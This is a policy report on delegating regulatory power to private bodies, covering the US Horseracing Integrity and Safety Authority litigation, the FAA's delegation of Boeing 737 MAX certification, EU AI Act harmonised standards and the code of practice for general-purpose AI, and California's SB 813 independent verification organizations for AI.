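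### Which combinations survive

| Arrangement | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Private firms make binding rules and no agency can change them | Unlawful under *Carter Coal* |
| The agency must approve every rule that is consistent with the statute and cannot amend it | Unlawful, according to the Fifth Circuit in 2022 |
| The agency can refuse a rule on policy grounds but cannot amend it | Unsettled |
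| The agency must approve rules first and can also amend them | Safe on current rulings |
| The private body only gives advice, which has no effect until the agency accepts it | Safe under *Consumers' Research* |
| The private body investigates and punishes, and the agency reviews penalties afterwards | Contested between the Fifth and Sixth Circuits |
| The private body sues without any part for the agency | Contested; unlawful in the Fifth Circuit's view |
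| An expulsion takes effect before the agency can review it | Probably unlawful, according to the D.C. Circuit |

Courts have not settled the case in the third row, the ordinary formal veto in the lift-code example. The coal commission could change prices, and the FCC can revise the telephone company's estimates, so both agencies had more than a right to refuse. The Fifth Circuit objected in 2022 that the FTC could not question the Authority's policy choices, and a full right to refuse might have answered that objection. But the court also called the SEC's general power to make rules the "key distinction" between FINRA and the Authority. Congress then gave the FTC that power, so the courts never had to decide whether a full right to refuse would be enough without it.

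### What the test leaves out

The nondelegation doctrine concerns the relationship between a private body and the agency above it. A body can satisfy the doctrine even if its rules are poor, its procedures are unfair or the people it regulates reject it.

A Texas racing company argued that the Authority's directors have so much federal power that they are public officers, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the Authority is not part of the government because Congress did not create it and the government does not appoint its board. The lack of public appointments weakens the Authority's input legitimacy, but it also helped exempt the Authority from the constitutional rule requiring them. The Cato Institute argues that the directors' power should matter more than whether their organization is private. Duncan answered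 that the nondelegation doctrine still stops the government from giving unsupervised power to a private body.

The court also rejected a claim that people in the industry were regulating their competitors, which had been part of the problem in *Carter Coal*. The Act bars people with financial interests in the horses from the board, and the plaintiffs' only evidence of conflicts was the biographies of people who served the Authority. That evidence was too weak to support the claim in court, though a trainer might still reasonably worry about their independence.

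Other complaints concern the legitimacy of the disciplinary process. FBT Gibbons reports that the Authority and HIWU jointly appoint the arbitrator in a doping case. Critics say people who contest a charge also have little ability to collect evidence for their defence. The FTC could try to change such procedures by rule, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act without requiring the FTC to do so.

In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky, which is in the Sixth Circuit, held that the Authority's fee formula was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The formula weighted charges by prize money, and Churchill Downs, the company that owns the Kentucky Derby, had challenged a bill of about $2 million. The Authority now bases its fees on the number of times horses start in races. The Sixth Circuit had approved the Authority's structure four months before the ruling, but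 that approval did not ensure that its fees were fair.

Tupikova (2026), in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*, reports that in September the same company asked the FTC to examine the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. One of the sport's leading companies was thus seeking closer scrutiny from an agency that already had control over the Authority on paper.

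Some states reject the arrangement altogether. Court orders have kept the Authority from enforcing its rules in Louisiana and West Virginia. In June 2026 the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Liz Murrill applauds court victory for Louisiana horsemen* called the Act "federal overreach". Texas does not take part either, and its tracks cannot broadcast their races to other states for betting, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. These objections come partly from states that lost power in 2020, so stronger FTC control might not satisfy them and could even make the federal intrusion seem worse.

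The Authority defends itself mainly by pointing to its results. According to SCOTUSblog, it told the Supreme Court in 2024 that track conditions were improving, fewer horses were dying relative to the number racing, and betting was increasing. It had an interest in presenting its record well, since it was asking the Court to keep its powers in place. Racing injuries still killed at least 850 horses that year. If its rules did reduce deaths, the Authority has a claim to output legitimacy that does not depend on whether the FTC supervises its searches closely enough.

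## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration: delegated safety certification

The horseracing cases depended on whether an agency had enough legal power over a private body. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had plenty of legal power over Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left most of the checking to Boeing employees, and investigators later found that it had not properly understood the software that helped cause both crashes.

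### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of its design. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate such findings to qualified private persons. The FAA delegates them to companies through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which it created in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

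A company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) forms a unit of employees who inspect, test and make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose, paid and supervised about 1,500 of these employees. The unit is therefore part of the company it checks, whereas FINRA is at least separate from any one broker. But the unit only applies safety rules, which the FAA writes.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) gives the FAA strong powers over a company's ODA unit. The FAA can reserve findings for itself, and the unit cannot issue an approval until the FAA has made them. The FAA can also inspect the company's facilities and records at any time. It can suspend or end the authorization "for any reason", and in its guidance it calls an ODA "a privilege, not a right". The SEC, by contrast, must establish serious failings before it revokes FINRA's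 registration.

Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between its designees and the FAA's specialists, which saved the specialists time but cut them off from people who knew about problems. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

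The FAA meant to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could concentrate on new and critical ones, but it delegated far more. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

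### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. Boeing applied to amend the 737's original 1967 certificate, so the FAA's review focused on what had changed since earlier models.

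In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four designees knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed. Boeing later told the committee that its team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that, according to the same record, the team had also agreed to describe it differently to outsiders.

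Meanwhile, the FAA increased the number of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had at first kept safety documents related to MCAS for its own review and then delegated them too.

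In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

| FAA office | Role | Did it know about the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managed pilot training requirements | No |
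| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's designees | No |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in flight tests | Yes, but it did not tell the other offices |

That June, after a test flight, a designee questioned whether pilots could counteract MCAS if it activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments but concluded that the software violated no requirements, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA. On both fatal flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. The pilots on the flight operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air countered it more than 20 times before their aircraft hit the sea.

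### Why the FAA did not know

Boeing withheld information, but the FAA was poorly placed to notice. The international panel, quoted by the House committee, counted 45 FAA staff in the office that supervised Boeing's 1,500 designees. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of judging whether a design is safe. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's conclusion that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's work on MCAS because it knew too little about the system and had "limited involvement".

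The lift-code model accounts for what the ministry loses by refusing a proposal, but it assumes that the ministry knows what the proposal contains. The FAA could have refused MCAS, kept every document about it for its own review, or demanded Boeing's simulator results. It had no particular reason to do any of these because it did not know how powerful the software had become.

The law also had a gap, though in Boeing's duties rather than the FAA's powers. Designees did not have to report their concerns or the simulator result, and the committee acknowledged that they broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. The Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Weaknesses in that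 process still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

Designees also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The FAA could remove designees who failed in their duties, but it rarely did, and in one earlier case removal took more than three years.

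Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned about this arrangement in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. The agency planned to check less before approval and audit more afterwards. The unions argued that audits were unlikely to catch unsafe features, and that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. They had an interest in keeping the work with their members, but the MAX case soon provided strong evidence for their argument.

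### When the FAA knew and did not act

Better information would not always have been enough. Boeing's 787 airliner used lithium batteries, which catch fire more easily than older types. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided the batteries needed no enclosure. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

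The FAA was also slow to punish Boeing. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement investigations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties. Boeing also delivered MAX aircraft knowing that a warning required by the approved design did not work. As of September 2020, the FAA had not held Boeing accountable for this.

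The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, called the FAA's behaviour regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But FAA employees made similar complaints. In an internal survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's wider safety organization responded, so the most dissatisfied may have been overrepresented.

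### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company appoints as designees, and they may contact the agency directly. The FAA also cannot delegate findings on critical new features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA already had the power to refuse approval, so these provisions mostly give it more information and designees more independence.

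Two months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General still considered it unclear, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, whether the FAA's supervision could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against designees, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

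The FAA had also taken back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. From November 2019, the FAA issued these certificates itself for every new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it began doing the same for the 787.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about 16,000 feet above Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had opened the panel at Boeing's factory and had not put four bolts back. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision and the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement. By then the FAA had been signing the certificates for new MAX aircraft for four years. An official checking a finished aircraft cannot see that bolts are missing behind a cabin wall and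 has to rely on the factory's records, and Boeing had no record of this job.

The FAA used its powers more readily this time. It grounded similar aircraft the next day and limited MAX production to 38 a month, a cap it kept until October 2025. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a designee to approve an aircraft the designee thought did not comply. Later that month, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

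The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in 2025, but the rules in force in July 2026 still allow the agency to end it sooner for any reason. Yet the FAA is relying more on such organizations. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from an aviation trade association, reports that a new FAA order will eventually replace some individual designees with ODAs because organizations take less effort to manage.

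### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. Replacing Boeing's designees one for one would require more than 30 times as many people as the FAA had in the office that supervised them, and the agency would have to compete with Boeing to hire them. The company's engineers also know its aircraft better than any outsider. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for these reasons, and the FAA had done so in some form for more than 50 years.

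Commercial flying in the US became extremely safe during that time. The FAA reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, cited "one fatality in 10 years" to foreign regulators.

This is good evidence that delegation can coexist with safe flying, but weaker evidence for ODA, the programme Boeing used. The figures cover US airlines, so they leave out both MAX crashes, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Many of the aircraft flying in those years were also certified before the FAA fully introduced ODA in 2009. The 787 and the 737 MAX both went through ODA, and the FAA had to ground both.

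The international panel recommended that the FAA become more directly involved in the safety-critical parts of ODA projects, without proposing to end delegation. This would require additional experienced engineers, but far fewer than 1,500. Designees would still have a conflict of interest because their employer sets their pay. A milder form of this conflict arises when AI companies hire outside auditors.

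### How foreign regulators stopped deferring

Before the crashes, other countries had largely accepted the FAA's findings on American aircraft instead of repeating the work. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among the world's regulators.

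The European regulator insisted on giving its own approval to Boeing's changes to the MAX. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. China did not approve the changes until December 2021, though trade tensions with Washington may also have contributed to the delay.

Foreign governments could respond in this way because an airliner needs each country's permission to fly there. They had no such option with the root zone, since everyone relied on the same file. A regulator that distrusts the FAA can refuse an aircraft even though it has no say over Boeing or its designees. But few countries have enough engineers to examine flight-control software themselves, and countries like Indonesia and Ethiopia still have to decide whose certificate to trust. Their airlines operated the two flights that crashed, both outside the United States, killing 346 people.

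## European AI standards: private drafting under Commission control

The FAA writes aviation safety rules and lets Boeing's employees check aircraft against them. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, private bodies also write the standards that supply most of the rules' technical detail. The Act states in general terms what providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must achieve. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate and keep records of its operation.

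Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their members are national standards organizations. The Commission cites the standards it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards, and the EU has relied on them for product safety since 1985.

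Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but a company that uses another method has to show for itself that the method satisfies the Act. This is usually slower and riskier than following the standard.

### One standard, from request to citation

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The standard for this duty, EN 18286, was the first standard under the Act to complete the process.

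The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. Legally, the Commission can cite only standards it has requested, according to CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026). CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had judged this standard unsuitable because the standard used a different concept of risk and had a different overall objective. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new one.

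The Commission also followed the drafting closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission says attending meetings helps it find faults that would otherwise lead it to reject a standard. As in the lift-code model, a lack of formal refusals would therefore be weak evidence about how much influence it has.

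The draft of EN 18286 opened for comment, a stage called the enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. The national members normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC had decided that month that AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

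Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. The process took almost three and a half years, of which only the last three months came after adoption.

A provider that follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms. The presumption does not cover the Act's other requirements, so the provider still has to show by other means that, for example, its system is accurate and its training data are suitable.

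### Notified bodies

Under the Act, providers of most high-risk systems in areas such as credit, hiring and education check their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may do so only if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority designates and supervises. Many notified bodies are private companies. AI in products such as medical devices generally goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body too.

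A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, and the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. This makes it more clearly separate from the provider than Boeing's designees were from Boeing. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which therefore still has a commercial reason to keep the client.

Standards also affect who can become an assessor. Under Article 32 of the *EU AI Act*, a body that meets the relevant cited standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's criteria for notified bodies. If standards for biometric systems are missing, providers must use notified bodies even though those bodies have no agreed technical benchmark.

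### What the Commission can do about a bad standard

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the text follows EU procedures and meets the legal requirements. It can ask the committee to revise a standard but cannot rewrite the text itself, whereas the SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule.

The Commission can, however, adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. This gives the Commission a limited power of amendment, since it can replace a standard but not edit it.

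| Commission power | When it can use the power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse citation | The standard does not meet the Act's requirements or the Commission's request | Companies get no presumption of conformity from it |
| Restrict or withdraw citation | A member state or the European Parliament formally objects | Companies lose some or all of the presumption |
| Adopt common specifications | The standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text, and no citation is likely within a reasonable time | Companies can follow the Commission's text instead |

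Common specifications are hard for the Commission to adopt. It must consult an advisory forum and put its text through a procedure involving a committee of member states, according to the requirements reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If the standards are late because they are technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before adopting common specifications, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. It also needs enough staff to write them. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delays but had no plans to adopt common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and might issue guidance in the meantime.

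### How far late standards caused the postponement

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission revised its request in June 2025, but official accounts disagree about the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while a paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates. By October 2026, only EN 18286 had reached the Official Journal.

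Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and the Commission's veto was no help because there were almost no standards to refuse. In the lift-code model, the old code stays in force if the ministry rejects a new one, but AI providers had no old standard to fall back on. The EU could let the duties apply without standards, write common specifications or change the dates.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

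The late standards were a real cause of this delay. Under the Commission's original plan, published in November 2025, the duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*). If the Commission had been using the standards only as an excuse, it would have had little reason to let timely standards shorten the delay.

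The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules to delays in setting up national supervision and compliance assessment systems. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, companies were also lobbying for looser rules, and the US government had raised concerns. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites a count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in which 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with NGOs. Business had far more access by this count, but the count cannot show that lobbying changed the dates.

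The Act also never made its duties conditional on standards, since companies could comply in other ways. The final law dropped the proposed link between the dates and the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will not apply sooner if the standards arrive early. The late standards created a practical problem and gave legislators a strong argument for delay, but the length of the delay was a political choice.

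The postponement will also have permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might therefore remain outside the Act indefinitely. Companies whose experts help write the standards can benefit from delay, although this does not mean that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

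In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the other side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time. That time may be short. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on record-keeping by AI systems, *prEN 18229-1*, is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes as long as it took with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to adapt before the December deadline.

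### Meroni and the limits on delegation

EU law limits delegation through a doctrine that began with a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that evened out the cost of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges it had to pay.

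The Court of Justice ruled for Meroni in 1958. It held that an EU institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts can review their use against objective criteria, but not broad discretion, because that would move policy choices to a body without the institution's responsibility for them. The High Authority could refuse to approve the bodies' decisions, but the Court did not consider this enough. In the American nondelegation cases, by contrast, courts mostly ask whether an agency controls the private body.

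The Court softened the doctrine in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, restrict short selling (betting on falling prices) in emergencies. The Court upheld the power even though the agency had to make difficult judgments, because the law defined when it could act and courts could review its decisions. The Court also noted that the agency was a public EU body, unlike the bodies in Meroni. The ruling may therefore give little support for delegating similar power to private organizations such as CEN and CENELEC.

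Defenders of harmonised standards can answer that there is no such delegation, because following a standard is voluntary and the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. That answer is more convincing for plug dimensions than for AI. If the drafters of a standard decide how much error is tolerable in a hiring system, they are settling a question about discrimination as well as a technical one. The Court has not directly decided whether such a standard would comply with Meroni.

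### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had damaged a new building in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because, although a private body had written it, it was part of EU law. One of the Court's reasons was that the Commission starts the work on such standards, monitors it and decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal.

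The Ombudsman later quoted the ruling's reference to "detailed monitoring" when she questioned the Commission about AI standards. The Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and for quality control, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It also said it had strengthened its oversight of drafting since the ruling.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards organizations normally sell. The Court held that people's interest in reading the law overrode the commercial interest in charging for the standards, so the Commission had to disclose them.

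Neither ruling decided whether the public can see how the committee agreed on its text. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not EU law, because a standard has no legal effect before citation. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. But access that begins only at citation comes too late for anyone who wants to influence the text. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *European Ombudsman's Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had left open whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

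### Who writes the AI standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argues that a few large companies dominate the AI standards work. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

Although the Commission supervises the committee, it has no official figures on the committee's membership and so could not settle the argument about dominance. The committee's online platform shows which national standards organization appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

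CEN-CENELEC defend their process as open, saying that all national members and stakeholders can take part in the enquiry. JTC 21 has also had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023. The group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is the best evidence against the charge of corporate dominance, but the experts described themselves, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't measure who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

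An open enquiry is also worth less if the committee can defer comments to the next version. For example, if a disability group objects to a draft, the Commission might cite the text before anyone addresses the objection.

Public money reduces the imbalance somewhat. The EU gives ANEC, a consumer group, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, receives €1.65 million and leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. It also defends industry's central role, since companies have the technical knowledge and are the standards' main users.

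In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Anjinho agreed with the complainant that more openness was needed. Her office can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different method for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. Providers can instead follow a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

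The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to lead the drafting. They began in September 2024, published successive drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The lead drafters also met model providers in separate workshops. The final text appeared in July 2025, two months late.

The AI Office and a board of national representatives then assessed the code and found it adequate. If the drafting had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules by its own legal act, without the companies' agreement. Public authorities also chose the code's lead drafters, whereas for harmonised standards the Commission sets the task but does not choose who carries it out.

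The code offers companies less legal certainty than harmonised standards or common specifications, because only those give them a presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Providers that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

The code was quicker to write partly because it leaves more open. One of its commitments requires providers to assign responsibility for managing the most serious risks, which includes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October 2026, is devoted to interpreting that commitment and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

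## California's independent verification organizations

Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California approves private organizations to assess AI systems, whereas Europe's standards bodies write rules that companies apply to their systems. The law calls these assessors independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers don't have to hire one. A March 2025 version of the bill would have given private assessors much more power, including the power to protect developers from lawsuits.

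### The 2025 bill and its liability shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In March its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for private regulators of AI.

Under this proposal, California's attorney general would designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit its own plan for auditing AI models and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An MRO would certify models and withdraw certification from those that no longer met its requirements.

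If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence against a damages claim unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

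The attorney general would have had little control over the MROs. The bill did not let the attorney general change an applicant's plan, only accept or reject it, like the ministry in the lift-code model. It also required the attorney general to designate at least one applicant. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of bodies could qualify, including itself. With so few candidates, the attorney general might have had to accept a weak plan.

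### From private regulators to voluntary assessors

After the Judiciary Committee's criticism, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could overcome it with evidence. The bill then stalled in another committee in May 2025. When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption and gave the attorney general's role to a state commission.

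By July, the plan called for a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one that would let developers show they did substantially more than the law required. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in fields as different as medicine, finance and transport.

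In August legislators dropped the commission and its standards and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department. The Assembly passed this version 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted it 37 to 0 the same day.

### What the law asks of a verifier

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria for designating verifiers. An applicant must then provide evidence of its competence and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The law prescribes no tests, so applicants propose their own and the agency decides which applicants to designate.

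The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether the applicant is free of "operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses. A draft from late August had also barred financial dependence. The last amendment, on 26 August, removed that ban and allowed verifiers to charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

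A verifier could therefore earn most of its income from one developer. The agency could try to prevent this through its criteria, because the law requires the agency to consider whether a verifier keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. But the law sets no limit on how much of a verifier's income may come from a single client.

Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the verifier's standards and methods and describes any relevant changes in its governance or funding. The verifier may remove trade secrets and security information, but it must explain what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to report how many models it assessed or what it found. The 2025 bill would have required private regulators to report their certifications and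 their combined assessment results.

The agency can refuse an application, and it must create procedures for suspending or ending a designation in cases of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, or conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence or integrity. The law gives the agency no power to overturn a particular assessment or stop the release of a model. It also sets no expiry date for designations, whereas under the 2025 bill a verifier would have had to justify itself again after three years.

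McNerney's office called California's framework "first-in-the-nation" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Virginia had approved its own law on independent verification organizations five months earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

### What a developer gains

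Hiring a verifier does not give a developer immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from the developer's model, an audit performed under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can use the audit to argue that it took care, and the injured person can argue that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored its warnings.

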